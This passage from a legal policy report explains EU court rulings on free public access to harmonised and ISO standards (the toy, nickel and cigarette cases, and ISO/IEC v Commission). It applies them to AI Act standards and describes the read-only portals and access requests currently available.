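A single sales figure can also be misleading. The number of publications sold in the IEC's own shop fell by 21% between 2021 and 2025, but royalties from resellers rose by 31% and those from national committees by 28%. Buyers may have moved to other shops, so the fall is not necessarily an effect of free copies.

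A better test would track sales of particular standards before and after they became free to read, and compare them with sales of similar standards that stayed paywalled. US courts have looked for lost sales in disputes over standards written into law, and in 2023 a federal appeals court found little proof of them.

The effect of free access on sales probably depends on what is free. If the free version could only be read on screen, a company that needs to search a standard, mark it up and circulate it would still have reason to buy a copy. A free PDF would remove most of the reason to buy. BSI already sells very small firms a subscription to view its whole catalogue online, but only a little over 400 have subscribed, according to CEN. Either few of them want to read standards on screen or few know about the offer, and BSI plans to make it easier to find.

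Standards bodies could still sell extras if the basic text were free. The IEC, for example, sells editions with experts' comments and "redline" editions that mark the changes from the previous version. Together with its other value-added products, these brought in CHF 1.7 million before deductions in 2025, down from CHF 2.2 million in 2021. Many of these products contain the text of the standard, so free access could reduce their sales too. At their present level, sales of these products could replace only about a tenth of what the IEC earns from sales and royalties.

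## What did the EU's top court decide in the Public.Resource.Org case?

On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the European Commission was wrong to refuse two non-profit groups free access to four harmonised standards. The court held that these standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. It did not decide whether copyright protects such standards. The case concerned toys and nickel, but most of the reasoning also applies to AI Act standards once the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal.

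### The request and the refusal

Public.Resource.Org, founded by Carl Malamud, is an American non-profit that campaigns for free access to the law and has fought similar disputes in US courts. In 2018 it and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards by CEN, which Advocate General Medina (2023) lists in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission and Others*. Three supported the Toy Safety Directive. Two of these covered chemistry sets and other chemical toys, and the third covered N-nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that includes carcinogens. The fourth supported REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, and described how to simulate wear on coated items so that a laboratory can detect the nickel they release. Buying all four would have cost nearly €1,200, according to CircleID's *A Landmark Standards Human Rights Judgment* (2024).

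The groups relied mainly on the access-to-documents regulation, (EC) No 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to access documents held by the EU institutions. Under Article 4(2), an institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Commission refused the groups' request on commercial grounds in November 2018 and confirmed its refusal in January 2019.

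The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled for the Commission in July 2021 (case T-185/19). It accepted that the standards were creative enough for copyright, partly because texts of that length must have required their authors to make choices. It also accepted that free disclosure would sharply reduce CEN's fees. The court found that the groups had not identified the source of any constitutional principle requiring free access. It gave more weight to keeping the standardisation system working than to the public interest in free access, and noted that people could already buy the standards or consult them in certain libraries. CEN and CENELEC's *The General Court of the EU affirms copyright of harmonized standards* (2021) presented the ruling as confirming their rights.

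### Two earlier cases: Fra.bo and James Elliott

The groups appealed. By then the Court of Justice had twice looked beyond the voluntary status of a standard to its effects.

Fra.bo, decided in 2012, concerned copper fittings for water pipes. DVGW, a private German association, wrote standards for drinking-water products and certified products against them. It refused to recognise a test report from an Italian laboratory it had not approved. The question was whether EU rules on the free movement of goods, which normally bind governments, also applied to a private association.

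The Court held that they did. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) gives the Court's reasons: German law treated certified products as compliant, the alternative of an independent expert's report was too costly and cumbersome to be much use, and almost all German customers bought certified fittings. In practice, DVGW therefore controlled entry to the German market. Kanevskaia treats Fra.bo as the start of the case law on the binding force of harmonised standards. DVGW's standards were not harmonised, but the Court's approach of asking what happens to a company that does without the standard proved useful later.

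The second case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction built on a layer of crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the centre unusable, and repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the stone contained pyrite and did not meet the sulphur requirements of I.S. EN 13242:2002, the Irish edition of a harmonised standard. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret a text written by a private body.

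In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". Whether a product is presumed to conform depends on the standard's clauses. The Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and triggers its legal effects by publishing the reference. Companies may prove compliance by other means, but the judges held that this does not remove the standard's legal effects.

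That status has limits. In the same judgment, the Court held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how or when to test the stone in a contract dispute. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) goes further and argues that the phrase "part of EU law" concerned only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That interpretation became much harder to defend in March 2024, when the Court relied on the same status to decide who may read a standard.

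### The Advocate General's opinion

An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a non-binding solution before the judges rule. In June 2023 Medina advised them to order disclosure and to hold that copyright does not protect harmonised standards at all.

Medina first concluded in the opinion that the Commission adopts harmonised standards, or at least does so together with the standards bodies. She reasoned that the Commission controls the process from the request to the citation, while the standards bodies do only the preparatory work.

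Medina then argued that harmonised standards are voluntary only in theory, because no rational company would give up the presumption of conformity and take on the burden of proof. People who want to check a product also need the standard. Medina's example is a Toy Safety Directive rule against substances likely to explode. The directive states the aim, but only the standard lists the substances and maximum quantities allowed in a chemistry set, so a parent can't check the set against the law without it.

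From this, Medina concluded that the rule of law requires free access to harmonised standards and that their full text should appear in the Official Journal. In her view, sales and a few library copies were not enough, and copyright could not prevent free access because these texts are part of the law. Medina noted that most EU countries exclude official texts from copyright, though Ireland does not, and that the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, leaves the choice to each country.

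In case the judges disagreed, Medina offered a narrower argument. EU copyright protects a work only if its author made free and creative choices, and skill and hard work are not enough. Committees often base standards on scientific tests, and both the legislation and the Commission's request limit what they can write. Medina therefore argued that the General Court was wrong to infer creativity from the standards' length.

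Medina was also unconvinced that disclosure would cause serious financial harm. At the hearing, CEN said that income from the sale of harmonised standards was about €2 million a year and that the Commission contributed about 20% of CEN's total budget. These figures undercut the claim that CEN itself would collapse, but not the concern about national bodies' sales.

### The Grand Chamber's reasoning

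The Grand Chamber, the 15-judge panel that hears the Court's most important cases, agreed that the groups should have had access but relied on fewer arguments. In their appeal, the groups had argued first that the exception for commercial interests did not apply, partly because the standards could not be copyrighted, and second that an overriding public interest justified disclosure even if the exception did apply. The judges accepted the second argument and found it unnecessary to examine the first.

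Alexandru Soroiu goes through the court's reasoning paragraph by paragraph in *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The judges first noted that the Commission starts, finances and supervises work on a harmonised standard and decides whether to cite it.

The judges then considered the standards' effects. REACH requires laboratories to use CEN's test methods for nickel, so that standard was compulsory. The toy standards were voluntary, but products that met them were presumed to comply with the law, and the judges thought it could be "difficult, or even impossible" for companies to prove compliance in another way. This is close to the reasoning in Fra.bo. The Court concluded that all four standards were part of EU law, as it had for another standard in James Elliott.

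That status matters because the EU is founded on the rule of law, which in the Court's view requires free access to EU law. People must be able to find out their rights and obligations, and they may need to read a standard to check whether a product or service complies. The Court also relied on the principle of openness, which allows citizens to hold the EU institutions to account. It found that these considerations together created an overriding public interest in disclosure, so it set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal.

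*Harmonized Standards in the Public Domain*, a critical study of the judgment, disputes the last step. It argues that harmonised standards are private documents that the Commission merely holds, and that the Court departed from its own case law by interpreting "overriding interest" too permissively. The criticism has some merit. The General Court had expected the groups to give specific reasons for needing these documents, whereas the Grand Chamber relied on features that every cited harmonised standard shares. If those features are enough, there is little left to weigh in each case. But requiring people to explain why they want to read the law would weaken their right to read it.

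### What the Court left open

Copyright is the largest remaining question. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), issued on the day of the judgment, CEN and CENELEC welcomed the fact that the judges had not followed Medina. They also pointed out that a right to receive a document does not remove copyright limits on copying or reusing it.

Their point about reuse is sound, but the statement's title overstates the ruling. The judges did not examine whether copyright exists, so they neither denied nor confirmed it. The General Court had supported CEN's copyright, but the Grand Chamber set that judgment aside, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* records.

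Soroiu argues the opposite, that the Court implicitly challenged the copyright. If standards bodies kept full control over copying and distribution, they could undermine the free access that the judges wanted. That concern is reasonable, but the groups asked only for access, and a court can require that people be allowed to read a document without permitting them to republish it.

In April 2026, the Court ruled that certain ISO standards built into EU law must be available to the people affected, even when intellectual property protects them (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*). CEN and CENELEC (2026) observed that the judges had "once again" not ruled on whether copyright exists in such standards.

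A researcher studying AI companies might obtain EN 18286, the quality management standard, from the Commission. If Medina is right, the researcher could post the whole text online or publish a translation. If CEN and CENELEC are right, the researcher could read it and explain its requirements in other words, but would normally need permission to republish it. Every other reader would then have to request it separately or buy a copy.

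Medina's argument that nobody can own the law applies to EN 18286 as much as to a nickel test. The originality argument is probably weaker for AI standards, because a committee has more freedom in how it arranges and explains management procedures than in how it describes a laboratory method. If the Court accepted only the originality argument, copyright might have to be decided standard by standard.

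It is also unclear whether the Commission must publish harmonised standards or only supply them on request. The judges annulled the Commission's refusal to grant access but did not order publication. Soroiu nevertheless finds a duty to publish in their reasoning, because having to make a request burdens people who want to know the law. Zhou, Tissing and van den Oetelaar (2025) reach a similar view in *Copyright and Standards*, a project carried out with Public.Resource.Org, but concede that the judgment "technically resolved an access request". Until the Court rules on publication, the safer reading is that the judgment gives only a right to request the documents.

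The affected parties also disagree about how widely the judgment applies. DIN's *ECJ strengthens the proven division of labour* describes a right of access to certain harmonised standards that lay down specific safety requirements. BEAMA's *European Court of Justice Judgment on Free Standards* (2024), a note from a British trade association, expects the ruling to apply in practice to every harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. LexisNexis' *Overriding public interest requires disclosure of EU harmonised standards* (2024) also reads it broadly, as covering standards that are mandatory or that create a presumption of conformity with safety requirements. The broader view fits the reasoning better, since the judges relied on the presumption and the Commission's role, neither of which is specific to toys. But a right limited to safety requirements might not cover every standard under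 the AI Act, because the Act also protects fundamental rights.

### Applying the judgment to AI Act standards

The Court's findings about the Commission's role readily apply to AI standards, because the Commission requests, reviews and cites them in the same way. The findings about legal effects apply with one qualification. AI standards are voluntary, like those for toys, and how hard it is to do without them depends on the product. Without them, a provider of face recognition software would need an outside assessment, but a provider of CV-sorting software assesses itself either way, so calling the alternative "impossible" would be an exaggeration. The second provider would still give up the presumption of conformity, and James Elliott supports the view that this presumption is a legal effect even when there are other ways to show conformity.

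Because Article 40 is worded inconsistently, someone opposing disclosure of EN 18286 could argue that the presumption does not cover quality management, so the standard has no legal effect on the duty it describes. That argument is unlikely to succeed, given the 2026 amendment and the Commission's decision to cite the standard. But a claim for access to a standard on accuracy or data governance, once that standard is cited, would not face this objection.

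EN 18286 has had the same status as the standards in the toy case since its citation took effect on 14 October 2026. Few companies need the presumption of conformity yet, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later. But companies and the people affected by their products need to know the rules before they apply, so the delay does not justify withholding the text.

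The case for an overriding public interest is at least as strong for AI as for toys. The parent in Medina's example needed the standard to learn which chemicals a toy could contain. A job applicant needs the accuracy standard to learn how accurate a hiring system must be, because the AI Act itself gives no metric or threshold.

#### What changes when fundamental rights are at stake

The applicants in the toy case could point to allergies and cancer, and Medina relied partly on the EU's duty to protect consumers. The harm from recruitment software is more likely to be discrimination, and the person harmed is often not the customer. DIN's reading emphasizes specific safety requirements, so it might leave that person without a right of access. The Court's reasoning gives little support for such a gap, because the judges based their decision on people's ability to know and check the law. People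 need to be able to check a law against discrimination as much as a limit on nickel. Soroiu expects the ruling to support public scrutiny of the AI Act for this reason.

Standards that affect fundamental rights also involve political judgements. Chemists can measure how much nickel a watch strap releases, although somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable. For a CV-sorting tool, even the choice of measurement can be contentious. If 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women apply for jobs, and the tool rejects 10 of the men and 20 of the women, a standard could require equal error rates, allow a difference below some threshold, or let the provider justify the difference in writing. Engineers can calculate the rates, but that doesn't settle which difference is acceptable.

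Medina noted that the Commission may delegate only technical tasks to standards bodies and must not give them political discretion. Free access would let outsiders see whether an AI standard respects that limit, but it wouldn't correct a violation. Someone who objected to the threshold would still need to challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard or press for a change in the law.

The Court stressed that harmonised standards can specify people's rights and obligations. Standards bodies can reasonably object that EN 18286 mostly concerns a company's internal procedures and gives a rejected applicant no new right to a job or an explanation. But the company could rely on the standard when an authority asks whether it met its duties, so the applicant would have an interest in knowing what the company had to do.

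Reading the standard would still not be enough for a job applicant to check whether recruitment software complies with it. An applicant usually can't test the software or see the company's records, whereas a consumer group can buy a toy and send it to a laboratory. The standard can help the applicant write a complaint by showing which tests and records should exist, but the judgment gives no right to see the results.

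#### Standards that the Commission has not cited

A standard does not become part of EU law when CEN and CENELEC publish it. Under James Elliott, its legal effects depend on the Commission publishing a reference to it, and Medina treated everything before that as preparation. EN 18286 was between these two steps for 76 days, from 30 July to 14 October 2026. Companies could buy and use it during that time, but it gave them no presumption of conformity.

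A person could still have asked the Commission for a copy, since the access-to-documents regulation covers any document the Commission holds, but the exception for commercial interests would have been an obstacle. In the toy case, the court overrode that exception mainly because the standards were already law, and this reason doesn't apply to standards that haven't yet been cited.

There is a good argument for access before a standard is cited. Citation gives the standard its legal effect, so the preceding weeks are the last chance to persuade the Commission not to cite it, or to seek conditions. The principle of openness supports access at that stage, and Medina pointed to earlier rulings that favour disclosing documents used in making legislation. But the Grand Chamber did not consider an uncited standard, and a request based on openness alone would be much less certain to succeed.

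The same uncertainty affects any AI standard that the Commission declines to cite. It also affects international standards that CEN and CENELEC have adopted without a citation under the Act, such as ISO/IEC 42001. The judgment gives the public no clear right to read these documents for free.

An uncited document can determine whether a product meets a cited standard. In James Elliott, the harmonised standard set categories for sulphur content but referred users to another standard, EN 1744-1, for the test. CEN had adopted EN 1744-1 without a request from the Commission. A normative reference in an AI standard could raise the same problem. There is a strong case for treating the test method as part of the same legal rule, but the Court did not have to decide that point for the four toy standards in Public.Resource.Org.

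## Does the right of access cover ISO and IEC standards?

The right of access covers an ISO or IEC standard that EU legislation makes compulsory. The Court of Justice decided this on 21 April 2026, in a dispute about cigarettes. AI standards are more likely to raise the question of whether the right also covers ISO and IEC text inside a harmonised standard. In December 2024, ISO and the IEC sued the Commission over the release of their standards, and no judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

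The question matters for AI because JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC standard whole, adapt parts of it, or refer users to it. The draft of EN 18286 contained definitions taken from ISO documents, and the logging standard may draw on ISO/IEC 24970. Harmes-Liedtke writes in *Free Access to Harmonised Standards* that ISO and the IEC keep the copyright in the underlying texts. Both organisations are outside the EU and sell the same text worldwide, so a free copy released in the EU could reduce their sales in countries such as Japan or Brazil.

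### A cigarette test that dilutes the smoke

The EU's Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40/EU) limits each cigarette's emissions to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Laboratories must measure tar by ISO 4387, nicotine by ISO 10315 and carbon monoxide by ISO 8454, and determine the accuracy of the results by ISO 8243. The directive cites the four standards by number, but the EU never published their text in the Official Journal.

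Cigarette filters have small holes that let in air and dilute the smoke when a laboratory machine draws on the cigarette. Smokers cover the holes with their fingers and lips, so they inhale more than the machine records. Real emissions are two to three times higher on average, according to TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026). On that estimate, a cigarette that passes the test with 9 mg of tar gives the smoker 18 to 27 mg. TabakNee is the website of an anti-smoking group that was a party to the case, but it reports that the Dutch public health institute twice found that the test greatly underestimates emissions.

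That group is the Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, or Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation. In the summer of 2018, it and 14 other entities asked the Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA, to enforce the limits and order cigarettes that exceeded them off the market. They wanted the authority to use another method, "Canadian Intense", in which the laboratory blocks the holes and takes larger puffs. The NVWA refused, and the foundation went to the District Court in Rotterdam, which referred questions to the Court of Justice in 2020.

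### The 2022 judgment

The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2022, in case C-160/20. The court's press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), sets out the reasoning. The judges first upheld the directive. Lawmakers may refer to a private body's standards if the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect. The tobacco industry's participation in ISO's work on the methods did not make the directive invalid. The judges could not assess its validity using the studies the Dutch court had mentioned, because those appeared after the EU adopted the directive in April 2014.

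The Court also held that standards made mandatory by EU legislation bind the public generally only if they appear in the Official Journal, because the principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to find out what the law demands of them. Companies are bound even without that publication because they can get the official text from national standards bodies. The ISO method therefore bound a cigarette manufacturer but apparently not a health charity.

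If the ISO method did not bind someone, the national court had to look for a method suitable for measuring emissions from a cigarette smoked as intended. That method also had to be based on a high level of health protection, especially for young people.

The foundation's lawyer, Phon van den Biesen, said the Court had effectively thrown the ISO method in the bin (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The Rotterdam court largely agreed, ruling that the ISO standards could not be enforced against the foundation and that the method was inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of covered filter holes. It ordered the NVWA to make a new decision.

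The authority, the Dutch health ministry and several tobacco companies appealed. The foundation had read the standards in the library of NEN, the Dutch national standards body, which the 2022 judgment had not addressed. The appeal court, the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven, then asked the Court of Justice about this fact.

In TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court*, the foundation's lawyer explains two readings of the 2022 judgment that Advocate General Emiliou considered. Under the restrictive reading, a court may turn to another method only if manufacturers cannot get the standards. Under the broad reading, it may also do so if someone like the foundation cannot get them. Emiliou recommended the restrictive reading in September 2025, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *The CJEU questioned on the validity of cigarette emission measurements*.

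### The April 2026 judgment

The Grand Chamber ruled in the second case, C-155/24, on 21 April 2026. The foundation won on the right to read a standard but lost on the duty to follow it, which the court treated as a separate matter.

The judges went further on access than in the toy case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026) explains that the rule of law requires free access to ISO standards that EU legislation makes mandatory. The foundation needed access to learn what the standards required and to ask the authorities to check that companies observed them. If someone requests such a standard under the access-to-documents regulation, the public interest in disclosure must prevail over the standards body's intellectual property rights. The operative part of the Court's *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026)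 requires a system of access that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory".

The foundation nevertheless could not ask a court to find a breach based on measurements from another test. The directive requires the ISO methods and mentions no others, so the foundation could avoid them only by relying on the 2022 ruling that unpublished standards do not bind the general public. That rule protects people from requirements they have no means of knowing. It did not help the foundation because all the parties in this case had seen the official text and could rely on it in court.

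Wanda de Kanter, who chairs the foundation, called the outcome "incomprehensible and unjust". Her complaint is understandable, because the foundation had weakened its own case by going to a library to read the method it was criticising. TabakNee suggests that someone who had not seen the standards might have more success. The operative part allows for that argument, since it mentions only individuals who have had access. But the argument would probably soon fail if the EU set up the free access that the Court requires, because challengers could then hardly claim they had no way of knowing the method.

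The foundation's underlying objection was that the measurement method was bad, which free access does not change. The case has gone back to the Dutch appeal court, but a change in EU law is more likely to fix the problem. Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) notes that the Commission has the power to adapt the measurement methods to scientific progress. TabakNee reports that the NVWA and the health ministry agree in principle that the present method is inadequate.

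#### Would the same limit apply to AI?

An NGO testing AI products would probably have more freedom than the foundation had, because the AI Act does not oblige anyone to use a harmonised standard and an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity. Suppose a harmonised standard let companies test CV-sorting software on neatly typed CVs, although many applicants send scans that the software misreads. The standard would have the same kind of flaw as the cigarette test, but the NGO could test the software on scanned CVs and send the results to the authority as evidence that the software lacks the "appropriate level of accuracy" that Article 15 requires. The authority would decide how much weight to give them.

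The NGO would still want to read the standard. Without it, the NGO could show that the software rejects good applicants but could not explain why the official test missed the problem.

### Who pays for access

The Court also held that the EU must bear the costs of providing access to the official versions of these standards, because the EU legislature chose to use the standards to impose obligations and protect people's interests. *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that this duty to bear the costs applies in particular where intellectual property rights protect the standards.

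The ruling requires the EU to pay, which it could do by buying a licence from ISO, although Clarke-Williams reported on the day of the ruling that ISO might have to make many standards free.

Neither the digest nor the press release defines the costs. They could be only the expense of running a website or answering requests, or they could include a payment to the owner for lost sales, which would be far larger. For example, ISO charges CHF 225 for ISO/IEC 42001, so it would lose CHF 90,000 in revenue if free access reduced sales by 400 copies. The press release mentions intellectual property, which makes it more likely that the Court had payments to owners in mind, because a standard that nobody owns would cost little to put online. But this is an inference, and the Court gave no formula for calculating the costs.

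### Does the judgment confirm the present approach?

CEN and CENELEC welcomed the April judgment as confirming "the current approach" to standards that form part of EU law, and said it left copyright protection untouched. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* reports their view that the EU has no immediate obligation to print the ISO standards in the Official Journal or organise access through its own institutions. They consider requests under the access-to-documents regulation, combined with the national adoption of international standards, to be enough.

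CEN and CENELEC are right that the judges did not require publication in the Official Journal. The judges held that the foundation could not rely on the lack of publication, and they asked for a system of access without prescribing where the text must appear. CEN and CENELEC are also right that the Court did not decide whether copyright exists in the standards.

But the Court held that the public interest in disclosure must prevail over copyright protection, so that protection is not quite "untouched". An owner cannot use its copyright to stop the Commission from giving a reader a copy of a standard, at least if EU legislation makes that standard mandatory.

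The claim that requests are enough is harder to reconcile with the text. According to the Court's digest, the guarantee of access means, "inter alia", that the public interest prevails when someone makes a request, which indicates that the guarantee includes more than a right to ask. Requiring each reader to write to the Commission and wait for an answer might keep access free of charge, but it is doubtful whether that access would be general and effective.

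National adoption does not meet the Court's conditions by itself either, because national bodies normally sell their editions. Some let visitors read standards in a library, as NEN did for the foundation. The foundation therefore could not claim ignorance, but the Court did not say that a reading room in one country is enough for everyone else. If CEN and CENELEC's "current approach" includes free reading online, it comes closer to what the Court described, and the answer then depends on which standards people can read and on what terms.

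CEN and CENELEC also described the judgment as being about harmonised standards, although it concerned ISO standards named in a directive. In doing so they treated the two kinds of standard alike, which helps people who want access to AI standards. ISO and the IEC argue that the two kinds are different.

### ISO and the IEC against the Commission

On 27 September 2024, less than seven months after the toy ruling, the Commission decided to grant access to ISO and IEC standards requested under the access-to-documents regulation. On 6 December, the two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision. The General Court's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), the official notice of case T-631/24, summarises their arguments.

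ISO and the IEC argue first that the toy ruling covered only harmonised standards, and that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest also justified disclosing international ones. They say it does not, because disclosure would seriously harm their commercial interests and intellectual property. The April judgment weakened this argument, since the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing ISO standards. ISO and the IEC can reply that the tobacco directive made those standards compulsory, whereas most harmonised standards are voluntary. But the Court treated compulsory and voluntary standards alike in the toy case.

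ISO and the IEC's second argument is that disclosure would harm the EU's international relations. The EU is bound by two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, one on intellectual property and one on technical barriers to trade. ISO and the IEC say that the agreement on technical barriers relies on their standards and gives them tasks that WTO members do not expect them to perform for free.

This argument could matter a great deal because, if disclosure would harm international relations, the Commission must refuse access, however strong the public interest in reading the document. But EU courts usually give the institutions wide discretion in judging such harm, and here the Commission chose disclosure. ISO and the IEC also allege that the Commission never considered the issue, which would be a stronger argument if they can show it.

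ISO and the IEC also rely on the right to property in Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They argue that, even if disclosure was lawful, the Commission took their intellectual property without paying fair compensation in good time. This claim looks stronger now that the Court has held that the EU must bear the costs of access. But it would not necessarily help them keep their standards behind a paywall, because a court could let the Commission release a standard and still require it to pay compensation.

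They also object that the Commission is willing to send the standards to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law does not apply. The objection has some merit, because the Court based the right of access on people's need to know EU law. But residence is a poor test of that need. A Korean company that sells recruitment software in Germany has to comply with the AI Act, and its engineers have as much reason to read the standards as engineers at its German competitors do.

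The last complaint, a procedural one, is that the Commission did not consult ISO and the IEC. The Commission must consult the owner of a document unless it is clear whether an exception applies. If ISO and the IEC won on this point alone, the Commission could consult them and then make the same decision again, so the judgment might leave the main question open.

Harmes-Liedtke described the case as still pending in March 2026, and there is no public sign of a ruling since. The losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, so the General Court's judgment may not be final. A new standardisation regulation could also change the rules in the meantime. Adach (2026) reported in October, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, that the Commission had published a proposal for one.

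The dispute may already be affecting which standards the Commission cites. Harmes-Liedtke writes that since the dispute began, the Commission has added only purely European standards to the Official Journal's lists, which is a problem for fields such as medical devices that rely heavily on ISO texts. EN 18286 fits this pattern but does not prove it, because the Commission had separate reasons for preferring a European text to ISO/IEC 42001. If the pattern holds, an AI standard that adopted an ISO/IEC text could be on sale for a long time without giving anyone a presumption of conformity.

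### Three ways into EU law

#### A law names the standard

The Tobacco Products Directive is the clearest example. It is settled that people must be able to read standards of this kind free of charge, at the EU's expense. The open questions are how the EU must organise access and how much it must pay the owners.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not name any ISO or IEC standard. The Commission could come close to adding one by adopting common specifications that instruct providers to use an ISO/IEC test method. There would then be a strong case that the method had to be as free to read as the specifications.

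#### A harmonised standard adopts the text

CEN and CENELEC might adopt ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, and the Commission might then cite the European edition under the AI Act. That edition would be a harmonised standard with legal effects, even though its technical text came from ISO and the IEC. Under the reasoning in the toy case, the public should have access to it. Otherwise, two AI standards with identical legal effects could be treated differently, one free and the other paywalled, because the European committee wrote one and took the other from ISO and the IEC, which would be odd.

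The principle therefore favours access, but this is in dispute in Case T-631/24. The same applies to a European standard that borrows only some ISO/IEC clauses. Releasing such a standard with the borrowed clauses blacked out would be impractical, because a reader might lose the definitions that the remaining requirements depend on.

#### A harmonised standard only refers to the text

Access is least settled when a cited standard relies on another document without reproducing it, for example if an accuracy standard had a normative reference to an ISO/IEC test method. The Court's reasons for access in the cigarette case apply well here, because the foundation also needed a test method to find out whether products met a limit. But the April ruling covers standards that EU legislation makes mandatory, whereas the accuracy standard would be voluntary and would only refer to the test method. The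 case for access to a document listed only as background reading would be much weaker, since users can apply the standard without it.

The access-to-documents regulation covers only documents that an EU institution holds, and the Commission may not hold every ISO/IEC document to which a harmonised standard refers. A request to the Commission for a document it does not hold would fail, however strong the public interest in reading it.

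## What can a member of the public read today, and on what terms?

A member of the public can read a few harmonised standards for free on the national standards bodies' portals, and can ask the European Commission for others. Both routes usually give read-only access, which means that readers who register can view the standard on screen for free but may not download, print or copy it. For any other standard, they have to buy a copy or find a library that holds one.

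### The national portals

The portals exist because the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed, after the toy case of March 2024, to open the four disputed standards to everyone. Danish Standards' *Public access portal related to case C-588/21 P is now accessible* (2024) announced the Danish portal on 28 June 2024 and reported that all 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC were to put their own editions on a portal.

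A reader can start at CEN-CENELEC's *Welcome to the CEN and CENELEC web portal*, which links to the national portals, and choose a country. In Sweden, readers fill in the registration form on SIS's *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards*, and in Denmark they register in the national body's web shop. In Italy, UNI's *Webportal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards* requires readers to identify themselves and install a plug-in called FileOpen, so someone could not use it on an office computer that blocks new software.

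CEN-CENELEC's page lists no AI standards. It has only the three toy standards and the nickel standard from the court case. Of these four, three were no longer in force when the Danish portal opened, and the Commission included them only because they were part of the case. Danish Standards said at the time that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had not decided whether to add others.

The terms are almost identical in Sweden, Italy and Denmark. Access is for the "direct information of the registered user only", so a reader may not download, print, reproduce or distribute the text. Under the terms, changes to the legal framework can also affect access, so a standard on a portal today may later be removed.

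The terms of Danish Standards' *Read Only Portal* now make an exception for uses that the law authorises, such as those under a copyright exception. The June 2024 terms did not include this exception. It helps a journalist who wants to quote a clause, though they may have to retype it from the screen.

The portals also reserve all rights over text and data mining. A university researcher may still have a legal right to analyse a standard by computer, but no practical way to get the text out of the viewer.

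Libraries offer a much wider selection. Danish readers can consult all standards at the Royal Library in Aarhus and Copenhagen, at the Technical University of Denmark, or by appointment at Danish Standards. This helps a student in Copenhagen much more than someone three hours away who wants to check one definition.

### Asking the Commission for a standard

An applicant using the access-to-documents regulation names the document on the Commission's online request portal or in an email. The Commission then has 15 working days from registration to reply and can extend this by another 15. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the applicant can ask it to review its position by sending a confirmatory application. After that, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the General Court.

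The law gives little indication of how this works for standards, but some applicants have left a public record on AskTheEU.org, which publishes requests to EU institutions and the replies. On 6 March 2024, the day after the toy judgment, the Hamburg lawyer Schmalenberger asked for every harmonised standard (*Harmonised standards*, 2024). Schmalenberger later added that a download link would be enough.

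The Commission estimated that the request covered about 8,000 files. It said that EU case law allows an institution to negotiate the number of documents but not the deadline, and it offered to handle 15 to 20 standards. Schmalenberger picked 20 on medical devices. The Commission's health department counted about 70 files for these, because the list involved international standards, amendments and corrections as well as the European texts. It said it couldn't meet the normal deadline for those either. It eventually sent a letter labelled as a positive reply, and AskTheEU.org records the request as partially successful.

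At 70 files per request, obtaining all 8,000 would take 115 requests. If the applicant made them one after another and each took the full 30 working days, the last reply would arrive after more than 13 years. Making them all at once wouldn't help, because the Commission can treat a split request as a single large one.

A request for a single standard is more likely to succeed. In *Access to EN 474-5:2006+A2:2012*, Schmalenberger (2024) asked the Commission for a machinery standard in November 2024. The Commission first asked for a postal address, which it requires for requests sent by email but not through its own portal. It later extended the deadline to 15 January 2025, eight weeks after the request, because it was still consulting several of its departments. AskTheEU.org marks the request as successful. Two months is tolerable for an academic paper but too long for a journalist on a deadline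 or a job applicant who has only a few weeks to contest a rejection.

The Commission can only release documents it holds. In August 2025, according to the European Ombudsman, it told someone who had asked about AI standardisation that its digital department did not directly receive the committee's agendas and minutes. This should be less of an obstacle for a cited AI standard, because the Commission has to assess the text before citing it.

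### The dispute over read-only access

Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the two groups that won the toy case, have argued with the Commission ever since about what "access" means. The Commission gave them the four standards on 2 July 2024, according to a later decision (European Commission, 2024). When they asked for the standards again, officials replied that the groups already had them, which the groups contested on 25 July.

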